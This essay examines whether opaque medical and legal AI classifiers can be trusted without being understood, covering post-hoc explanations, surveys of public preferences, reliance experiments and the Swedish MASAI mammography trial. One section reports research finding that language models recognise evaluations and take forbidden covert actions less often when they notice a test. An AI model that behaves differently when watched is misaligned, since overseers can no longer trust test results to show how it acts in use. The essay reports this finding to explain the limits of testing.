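Understanding how something works doesn't guarantee that it can be trusted. Pharmacologists worked out in 1971 how aspirin relieves pain. About ten years later, American studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Doctors had given aspirin to children for decades. Researchers found the danger by comparing children who had taken aspirin with children who hadn't, not by reasoning from the known mechanism.

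Testing is therefore a good substitute for understanding when the patients a system could harm are fairly common, its mistakes show up quickly, and the system and its patients stay much the same. It is a poor substitute when the mistakes involve rare combinations of patient characteristics, or when a fault would be discovered only after a patient died.

Mayo also argues that a person who meets an anomalous case can throw out the formula and avert disaster. This advantage depends on the person noticing the anomaly, and most of the radiologists missed the gorilla in the lung scan.

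### Systems that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a system handles a case the same way in testing as in use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have strengthened the false impression that the cars were clean. The equivalent in the surgeon calculation would be one group of patients who appear only in trials and another who appear only in hospitals.

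Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but language models have acquired a similar ability through training. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported that models secretly took forbidden actions less often when their written reasoning mentioned being in a test. They also found some evidence that this awareness caused the difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. These findings are not evidence that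 ordinary image classifiers behave differently in tests. For systems that can, good test results are weaker evidence, and people need tests that the system can't tell from real use, monitoring after release, or some knowledge of its internal steps. Researchers used the first method to catch Volkswagen, by measuring its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

### Explanations that mislead

People who want understanding often ask developers for a post-hoc explanation, which lets them keep the black box. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that regulators shouldn't require one:

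1. A post-hoc explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that only approximates the black box.
2. The reasons it gives may therefore not be the ones behind the decision.
3. Users who see these reasons will think they understand the black box better than they do.
4. So a duty to provide them would add false confidence without adding safety.

They call the result "ersatz understanding". The explanations can also be unstable, since changing a few pixels may produce a very different one. Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and let doctors vary the input to see how the output changes. They compare medical AI to an approved drug, which many doctors prescribe without knowing how the trials were designed, because they trust the people who checked.

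Rudin (2018) makes a similar criticism in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* but draws a different conclusion. She writes that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when.

Those errors may also be most common where the explanation matters most. Suppose a simple rule agrees with a black box on 95% of 900 ordinary scans and 45% of 100 odd ones. The rule agrees on 855 + 45 = 900 of the 1,000 scans, or 90%, but a doctor who wants an explanation because a scan looks odd would get a wrong one more often than not.

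An explanation can also predict a model's decisions correctly while misdescribing how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race except indirectly, through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. ProPublica had described a pattern in the scores and treated it as the program's reasoning. The pattern may still matter to anyone worried about unfair outcomes, so Rudin would call such descriptions summaries or trends.

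Saliency maps, like Linsley's maps of the pixels that most affected a network's decision, have a similar problem. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one meant to explain why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

#### Useful approximations

The best reply is that an account can be partly false and still help. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "felicitous falsehoods" for the idealised models that scientists use. For example, the ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them, but physicists still learn a great deal from it. Páez thinks simplified models of a black box could work the same way. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that such explanations can improve users'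 grasp of how a system behaves, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions, even though they don't solve the whole problem.

The comparison with physics is only partly fair. Physicists have tested the gas law against real gases, so they know roughly when it fails, such as at very high pressure. Mayo quotes critics who say that developers rarely test explanations. A post-hoc explanation would be much more like the gas law if its error rate were known for specified kinds of cases.

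Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may find approximations helpful for forming hypotheses. Mayo similarly suggests using them to probe a model for bias and to contest its decisions. A wrong approximation does little harm when someone will test it, but is much more dangerous when a busy doctor takes it as the actual reason for the model's decision.

### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

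Hinton and London both assume that the black box is more accurate. If a readable model did just as well, nobody would have to choose between being cured and understanding the surgeon. Rudin argues that this is the normal situation when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure:

1. For data of this kind, readable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes.
2. People can check and correct a readable model more easily.
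3. So for high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box where a readable model performs as well.

Her best evidence comes from her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The messy records included free-text repair notes and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the team could read its models, it noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Fixing these and trying again improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found were simple.

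Rudin reports that three if-then rules found by a program predict arrests within two years as accurately as COMPAS does. A defendant could apply these rules to himself in a few seconds. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

One objection is that a photograph doesn't consist of meaningful facts, since one pixel's brightness means almost nothing on its own. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in vision, and Babic and colleagues think a general requirement for interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning. Rudin replies that engineers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy. One such design compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures and shows the user the matches. This is useful, but the user can't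 follow how the network calculates similarity the way a defendant can follow three rules.

Rudin's argument is therefore much stronger for courts and banks than for the image classifiers in the original argument. It still weakens the trust claim as a general rule. Opacity is easier to excuse when it brings some benefit, and for many decisions about people it may bring none. Rudin says she hasn't yet encountered a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. She also suggests that companies sell black boxes anyway because they couldn't charge much for a model made of three rules.

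Mayo points out that requiring people to choose a readable model when it is as accurate as an unreadable one doesn't settle how to establish accuracy. A readable model can also fail on unfamiliar patients, but someone reading it might see why in advance, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did when they read their formula and noticed that it overvalued bathrooms.

### What patients are owed

Patients may also want reasons because the decision is about their own bodies. Bjerring and Busch argue that black boxes conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together:

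1. A doctor should normally follow a source that she knows to be more accurate and better informed than she is.
2. Some AI systems will be such sources, and nobody will be able to follow their reasons.
3. A doctor can't share or discuss reasons that she doesn't have.
4. So a doctor who follows such a system will fail to support her patient's informed choice.

Bjerring and Busch assume that the AI outperforms doctors, so their argument doesn't depend on it making mistakes. The conflict worsens as the AI improves, because the doctor has more reason to follow it. Bjerring and Busch don't say which side should take priority.

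London's examples of aspirin and lithium support a natural objection to the view that trust requires understanding. Patients have consented to both drugs without anyone knowing how they worked. A patient choosing a treatment mainly needs to know the options, the likely results and the risks, and a well-tested black box can supply that information.

Choosing a treatment depends partly on values. Suppose one treatment gives a 70% chance of surviving five years with severe side effects, and another gives 65% with mild ones. A system that simply recommends the first ranks survival above comfort, and a patient who doesn't know this may accept a choice she would have rejected. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues on these grounds that people who want to make medical decisions by their own values have reason to prefer systems whose reasons they can follow.

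But the patient doesn't need to understand how the system arrived at 70% and 65%. If it reports the two chances and the side effects, she can do the weighing herself. Informed choice therefore requires transparency about what a recommendation takes into account, and much less about how a network reads a scan. (It also gives designers a good reason to build systems that estimate results instead of issuing recommendations.)

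*Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that proper care includes being able to explain a diagnosis, partly out of respect for the patient's dignity, and that doctors erode such care when they use black boxes without understanding their reasons. Many patients would probably want a doctor who can explain things, but they might not accept a lower chance of a cure to get one. Hatherley and colleagues cite citizens' juries that were less willing to make this trade in healthcare than elsewhere.

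### Contesting decisions and assigning responsibility

The patient in Hinton's example wants a cure, so the failure rate is most of what she needs to know. Someone a court keeps in jail may not care how often the program is right about other people, because he wants to know whether it was wrong about him.

COMPAS shows how such mistakes can arise even when a program works as intended. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

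1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

If each item has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 3% for the three rules, which use only age, sex and previous offences. Many errors in COMPAS forms will make no difference to the score, but Rudin says typing errors have sometimes determined whether people got bail. Trials of the system would not help a particular defendant find an error in his own form. He needs to see his data and know which items affected the result.

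A judge also has to know what a score leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes the score already covers it may fail to allow for it, and one who knows it doesn't may still struggle to work out how much to adjust an opaque number. A list of the inputs would solve the first problem, and a readable formula would help with the second, without anyone having to understand 100 million parameters.

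Sometimes people dispute the rule used to make a decision. Babic and colleagues, who otherwise prefer trials to explanations, imagine a system that decides which patients with kidney damage get one of a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, because people should know in advance how the decision works. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* similarly argues that families often dispute decisions to withdraw treatment because they can't tell whether doctors think the treatment is hopeless or are rationing it, and a more accurate prediction wouldn't help them tell.

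People worry that when a black box harms someone, nobody will be responsible, since nobody could have known what it would do. Babic and colleagues accept that an interpretable model makes it easier to retrace the steps to a mistake. They doubt that post-hoc explanations help, because an investigator may have to combine approximate explanations of several components and could end up further from the cause.

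But people often assign responsibility without knowing the cause in detail. If a dog bites a child, the owner may be to blame for letting it off the lead in a playground, even if nobody knows why it bit. A hospital could be to blame for using the AI surgeon on patients unlike those in its trials, or a developer for hiding how narrow the trials were. Records of the tests, the version in use and who approved it would usually establish that. How the system works matters more when the parties blame each other. If a vehicle like Pomerleau's swerved at a bridge, the developer might blame the camera and the camera's maker might blame the training, and someone would have to find out about the grass to settle it.

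Opacity matters least when people can check an answer before anyone acts on it. A researcher interviewed by AIhub, a website about AI research, accepts black boxes where a person can verify or correct the output afterwards, and where little depends on it, as in advertising. If a classifier marks a suspicious spot on a scan and a biopsy confirms cancer, the biopsy justifies the treatment. A decision not to treat is harder to justify this way when the classifier marks nothing, because nobody then orders a biopsy.

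## Surveys and experiments on what makes people trust a classifier

Philosophers argue about what trust in a classifier should depend on, while psychologists and computer scientists have studied what makes people trust one, by asking them for their views and observing how they use its answers.

Surveys and experiments can give opposite results, so it helps to distinguish stated trust, which is what people report in a questionnaire, from reliance, which is how much they act on a classifier's output. Correct reliance means acting on the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives the right yes-or-no answer for 80 of 100 scans. A doctor who accepts every answer gets 80 scans right. Another doctor accepts 75 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. She relies on the classifier less but gets 90 scans right, although both doctors might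 rate their trust in it at four out of five.

### What people say they want

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for political news reporting and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings were about the same whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68, where 3 meant "moderately important".

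Explainability mattered more to people when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines in a shortage. It mattered slightly less for more accurate AIs, but even at 90% accuracy the average rating was at least 3.72.

The researchers then asked people to choose between accuracy and explainability on a slider, with a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" AI at one end and the reverse at the other. People leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, even though they had rated explainability most important in those situations.

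The preference for accuracy was fairly weak. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so opinions must have varied widely. The slider was also biased towards accuracy, because nobody has any use for an AI that is "not at all accurate", however well its decisions are explained. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, and that the word "mistakes" may have influenced people.

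van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, reported on two citizens' juries, which gave people much longer to think. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry each spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing what they had heard. The organisers had chosen them from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England. For each of four scenarios, the jurors voted for one of three systems.

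| Scenario | Below expert accuracy, full explanation | Expert accuracy, partial explanation | Above expert accuracy, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Assessing offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons help to explain why they voted so differently in medicine. One group compared a kidney patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that she has won but not the order in which the balls came out. In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was a single best person for the job, so accuracy meant less to them, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to do better next time. In criminal justice, many worried that the data were biased and thought an explanation would help people to challenge a bad decision. (Some argued the other way, that an AI could correct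 the biases of individual police officers.)

The difference between medicine and the other fields may partly reflect who gave evidence. The medical witnesses included a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two scenarios, the witnesses were people who would use the system, such as recruiters, rather than people it would be used to assess. Juries of 18 can also differ by chance. On recruitment, 14 of the Coventry jurors chose the middle option, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between all three.

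Doctors may want explanations more than patients do, but the evidence on the two groups isn't comparable. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey by Diprose and colleagues in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. Nobody asked those physicians how much accuracy they would give up for explainability, and Nussberger's participants also favoured it until it meant less accuracy.

All these answers date from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. People have used AI far more since then, and may now want something different from it.

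### The illusion of understanding a doctor

People may demand explanations from AI partly because they wrongly believe they understand how human experts decide. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) tested this idea in five experiments with 2,699 people.

Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated how well they understood this process, explained it in writing, and then rated their understanding again. The second rating was significantly lower than the first among participants who read about the dermatologist, but not among those who read about the algorithm.

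Writing out the process exposes the illusion because people easily confuse knowing what an expert does with knowing how she does it. Most people know that a dermatologist looks at moles and picks out the dangerous ones, but when they have to list the steps, they find very little to put between "she looks at the mole" and "she decides".

In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) found the same pattern in three fields, with about 1,200 people from Mechanical Turk. Half of them rated their understanding from 1 to 7 before writing an explanation, and half did so afterwards.

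| Who makes the decision | Rating before writing | Rating after writing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading MRI scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to write a description nearly closed the gap in claimed understanding between the judge and the algorithm, from 1.39 points to 0.19. People still thought they understood recruiters somewhat better than the algorithm, by 0.80 points. The ratings for algorithms started lower and had less room to fall, which may account for part of the narrowing. But people clearly claimed to understand judges and radiologists much better before they had to describe their work than afterward.

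Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person would make it in a similar way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that it is very hard. Writing an explanation lowered the rating for the judge by 1.38 points among those told it was easy, but by only 0.48 among those told it was hard. The fall in the rating for the algorithm did not differ significantly between the two groups. In another experiment, asking people to describe how they differed from a radiologist reduced the fall from 1.06 points to 0.36.

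#### Whether the illusion affects what people use

Cadario and colleagues found that people who felt they understood human providers better were more reluctant to use algorithmic ones. A short explanation of the algorithm made people more willing to use it. One version was a diagram about the asymmetry, border, colour and diameter of moles. An explanation also worked in Google advertisements for a real skin-cancer app. An experiment by Bonezzi and colleagues linked the illusion of understanding human decision-making to greater trust in human decisions. This illusion is probably one reason people prefer human experts, though they may have others, such as wanting someone to blame if things go wrong.

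People can become more willing to use an algorithm without relying on it correctly. The diagram did not show how often the algorithm was right, and the maker of a much less accurate app could print the same one. A neural network trained on photographs of moles also might not use those four features. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak report in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation is available can make people feel that they understand an algorithm and rely on it without good reason.

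These experiments support the likeness claim insofar as they show people applying a double standard based partly on a mistake. But someone who discovers that she doesn't understand radiologists could respond by trusting radiologists less instead of trusting algorithms more. Bonezzi and colleagues warn against holding algorithms to higher standards than less accurate people. BPS Research Digest replied that the warning depends on algorithms really being more accurate, and that clear evidence of their accuracy would do more to persuade a sceptical public.

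### Explanations and stated trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis (2025) found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system was and how much its users trusted it. Other things also matter for trust, and the correlation doesn't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, built a program that estimated how positive or negative a person's mood was from their writing about their experiences. One version showed only an overall score. The other also coloured each word to show how it affected the score. In a study with 100 users, people expected the more transparent version to perform better but changed their minds after trying it, although both versions used the same model. Springer and Whittaker suspect that the colours distracted people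 and contradicted their simple theories of how the program worked. The program made frequent errors, and the colours let users see some that the overall score would have hidden, such as a word wrongly coloured red.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured stated trust and reliance in the same experiment. They asked people to label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then showed them the same tweets with a classifier's labels and let them answer again. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The researchers made the 3% version by training a copy of the best classifier on reversed labels. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw four highlighted words in each tweet, which were either the words that had most influenced the classifier or random ones.

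The researchers also checked that the truthful explanations were accurate. Given only the four influential words, a classifier produced the same label as for the whole tweet at least 97% of the time, compared with 72–77% for random words.

They had 286 usable responses, or about 32 for each of the nine combinations. The last two columns of this table show how often people switched to the classifier's label when they had the chance.

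| Classifier and explanation | Stated trust | Switched to a right label | Switched to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate, none | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 97% accurate, truthful | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% accurate, random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 76% accurate, none | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 76% accurate, truthful | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% accurate, random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |

Accuracy had the largest effect on stated trust, and none of the explanations raised it. With the best classifier, people who saw no explanation reported the most trust but were the least likely to follow the classifier when it was wrong. People who saw truthful explanations reported less trust but followed its mistakes six times as often. That figure is rough because the best classifier gave each participant only one chance to follow a mistake, and Papenmeier and colleagues call their measure of reliance ambiguous. Still,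 the contrast is a good reason not to treat questionnaire answers as a measure of what people will do.

Participants' stated trust in the 3% classifier was about 2.0 whatever the explanation. They also rated it much less predictable than the 97% classifier, although the two were equally predictable because the 3% classifier always gave the opposite label to the other. Anyone who noticed this could have reversed its answers and been right 97% of the time. Participants seem to have called a classifier predictable when it agreed with them. That works for tweets, which they could judge for themselves, but it would be little help to a patient looking at her own scan.

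### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known evidence that explanations can produce warranted trust comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They introduced LIME, a method for producing post-hoc explanations of any classifier's decisions. For a photograph, LIME works roughly like this:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with different patches greyed out, and record the classifier's output for each.
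3. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Show the user the patches with the largest weights.

The linear model needs to match the classifier only for pictures close to the original, so it can be much simpler than the classifier.

To test whether such explanations help people spot a bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow.

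At first, ten of the 27 students said they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the researchers showed them the same pictures with the explanations, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow.

The students' stated trust fell, as it should have. But the experiment had no good classifier for comparison, so we can't tell from the drop alone whether the explanations made the students more discerning or just more suspicious. It also had no group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and some students might have spotted the snow anyway. The increase from 12 to 25 students who blamed the snow is better evidence, because suspicion alone would not have led them to that answer.

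Another of their experiments did include a better option. They trained two classifiers to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The first had learned to use accidental features, such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them about atheism. The researchers had removed many such features from the second classifier's training data.

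| Classifier | Accuracy on the standard test | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier scored higher on the standard test. Mechanical Turk workers, who weren't experts in machine learning, were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations of a few decisions by each. In a follow-up, similar participants marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds, about 11 minutes in all, the retrained classifiers did much better on the new pages.

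In both experiments, people were asked to judge a classifier, as an engineer or a hospital's buyer would, and most knew enough about the subject to recognise a silly reason. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants were pricing apartments instead, and they didn't catch more of a model's errors when they could read its formula.

### Following the right answers

In ordinary use, people have to decide case by case whether to accept a classifier's answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. They arranged for the AI to be right about ten and wrong about two. One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw a map of the regions that had influenced the answer, a set of similar pictures, or a supporting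 explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Map of regions | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

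Written explanations look best in the last column, but mainly because the AI was usually right. They made people follow it more often in both kinds of case, and with ten right answers out of 12 the gains outweighed the losses:

10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1 ≈ 7.7

If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, written explanations would have lowered their accuracy by about 3.9 points, compared with 3.0 for confidence alone. The explanations made people rely on the AI more but did little to improve their judgment of when to rely on it.

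The mistakes in the written explanations were hard for a layperson to notice. In one case, the classifier had wrongly labeled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. The mole's two halves didn't match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited this. GPT-4V was also separate from the classifier, so its text gave reasons for the classifier's answer but didn't show how the classifier had reached it.

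Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the disease. They report that the doctors benefited from the AI and that written explanations did not mislead experienced doctors when the AI was wrong. However, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so its wrong answers could not have lowered their accuracy much. In both groups, people did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis.

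#### Teams of people and AI

Across all the explanation groups, the laypeople in Xu's experiment were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI. The AI alone was right 83.3% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. If a person's mistakes and the AI's are independent, both are wrong on about 5% of photographs (0.303 × 0.167), so someone who always knew when to accept the AI's answer would be right about 95% of the time.

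Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people get closer to that ideal in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They used AIs that were about as accurate as the participants, since a much more accurate AI leaves people with little to add. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering questions from a law-school admission test. People working with an AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't increase this advantage. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

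A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Explanations made no significant difference to the teams' performance. This is compatible with the correlation that Atf and Lewis found, because people can trust a system more without getting better at deciding when to believe it.

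*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) offers a possible reason. In its experiment, people who used interfaces with explanations trusted the AI more and felt they understood it better, which partly explained why they followed it too often. But participants who did better on a test of which features mattered to the AI also made better decisions with it. If this holds more widely, actual understanding helps people rely on an AI correctly, while the feeling of understanding mostly makes them rely on it more.

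### What a survey of preferences leaves open

The organisers told the jurors in Manchester and Coventry how accurate each system was. A hospital choosing a classifier has a test score, which may be misleading. Given the standard test scores of Ribeiro's two text classifiers, jurors who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the one that did worse on new web pages. So a person can value accuracy above everything else and still want an explanation, to check whether the classifier will be as accurate in use as it was on the test.

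Preferences also depend on beliefs that may be false. Many people who prefer a human radiologist think they understand how she reads a scan, but they may feel differently after trying to write down how she does it. Users in Springer and Whittaker's study preferred the transparent program until they tried it. People's survey answers might therefore change if they were better informed.

Trust in a classifier isn't warranted just because most people trust it, even if they are well informed. If all 36 jurors had trusted the stroke system, it would still have missed the same number of strokes. Whether it deserves their trust depends on how reliable it is for the patients who will use it, which the jurors could not measure.

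Surveys and juries are much better evidence about the other reasons people value explanations. A trial of a recruitment system can measure how often it picks good employees, but not how much a rejected applicant should care about learning why she failed. The jurors thought this mattered in recruitment, but much less for someone waiting for a kidney. Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should set different rules for different fields rather than entitle everyone to an explanation of every AI decision.

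## Trials, failures in use and legal rules

A trial on patients is the most direct way to find out how reliable a classifier is for them. A Swedish trial compared ordinary breast cancer screening with screening in which radiologists used an opaque classifier for more than 50,000 women.

### The MASAI trial

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the design of the trial, whose name is short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard in European screening. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara analysed the images first:

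1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score while they read. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious places, but the radiologists had instructions to read the images before switching the marks on.
4. The program flagged roughly the riskiest 1% as "extra-high risk". The radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
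5. Radiologists made the final decision about every woman.

The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. These matter because they include the cancers that screening missed. The last three rows of this table show the final figures, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

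| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

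With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. For interval cancers, the researchers set out to show only that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI procedure met this standard. The 12% difference could easily be chance, although Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes it as a reduction that the AI achieved.

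The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, so sensitivity was 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% without it. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the women in their group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have grown until the next screening, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that hadn't reached the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive kind of early cancer didn't become more common. These findings are encouraging, but the published results don't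 include deaths.

#### Nobody explained the network

The radiologists saw a score and some marks, with no account of how Transpara arrived at either, and its code is a trade secret. The trial is the best support so far for London's comparison with drugs, because it used the method doctors use to test treatments and showed that a procedure built around an opaque classifier works. Transpara underwent this kind of trial even though David Naylor had doubted that most such tools reasonably could.

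The trial didn't test whether understanding the program would help, since no group of radiologists used a version that someone had explained to them. It also provides little evidence about rare cases. Radiologists with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, while those without AI found 40. The difference may well be due to chance, but if the program were worse at finding lobular cancers, a trial of this size could hardly prove it. Someone who knew which features the network relied on might have a reason to suspect such a weakness or to stop worrying about it.

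#### Radiologists stayed in the process

The program flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall nearly all of those women but recalled only 38.9%, or about 255. Recalling the other 400 would have raised total recalls from 1,110 to about 1,510, so the low number of false alarms was partly due to the radiologists' decisions. The results apply to Transpara used with experienced radiologists under these rules, and a hospital can't use them to justify letting Transpara decide alone.

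The radiologists may also have got better at using the program. Cancer detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women, and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists became used to the program and perhaps trusted it more as they learned the outcomes for the women they had recalled. If so, their greater trust was reasonable, because they were seeing whether the program had been right.

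#### Other hospitals and newer versions

All the sites were in one part of Sweden and used one make of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists had years of experience. The researchers didn't record the women's ethnicity. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that all of this could limit how far the results apply elsewhere.

The trial tested version 1.7 of a program that its makers have since updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compares version 1.7 with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did no better with interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). The update looks like an improvement, but a hospital that installs it is using a version the trial didn't test,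 and its radiologists may have to relearn when to overrule the program.

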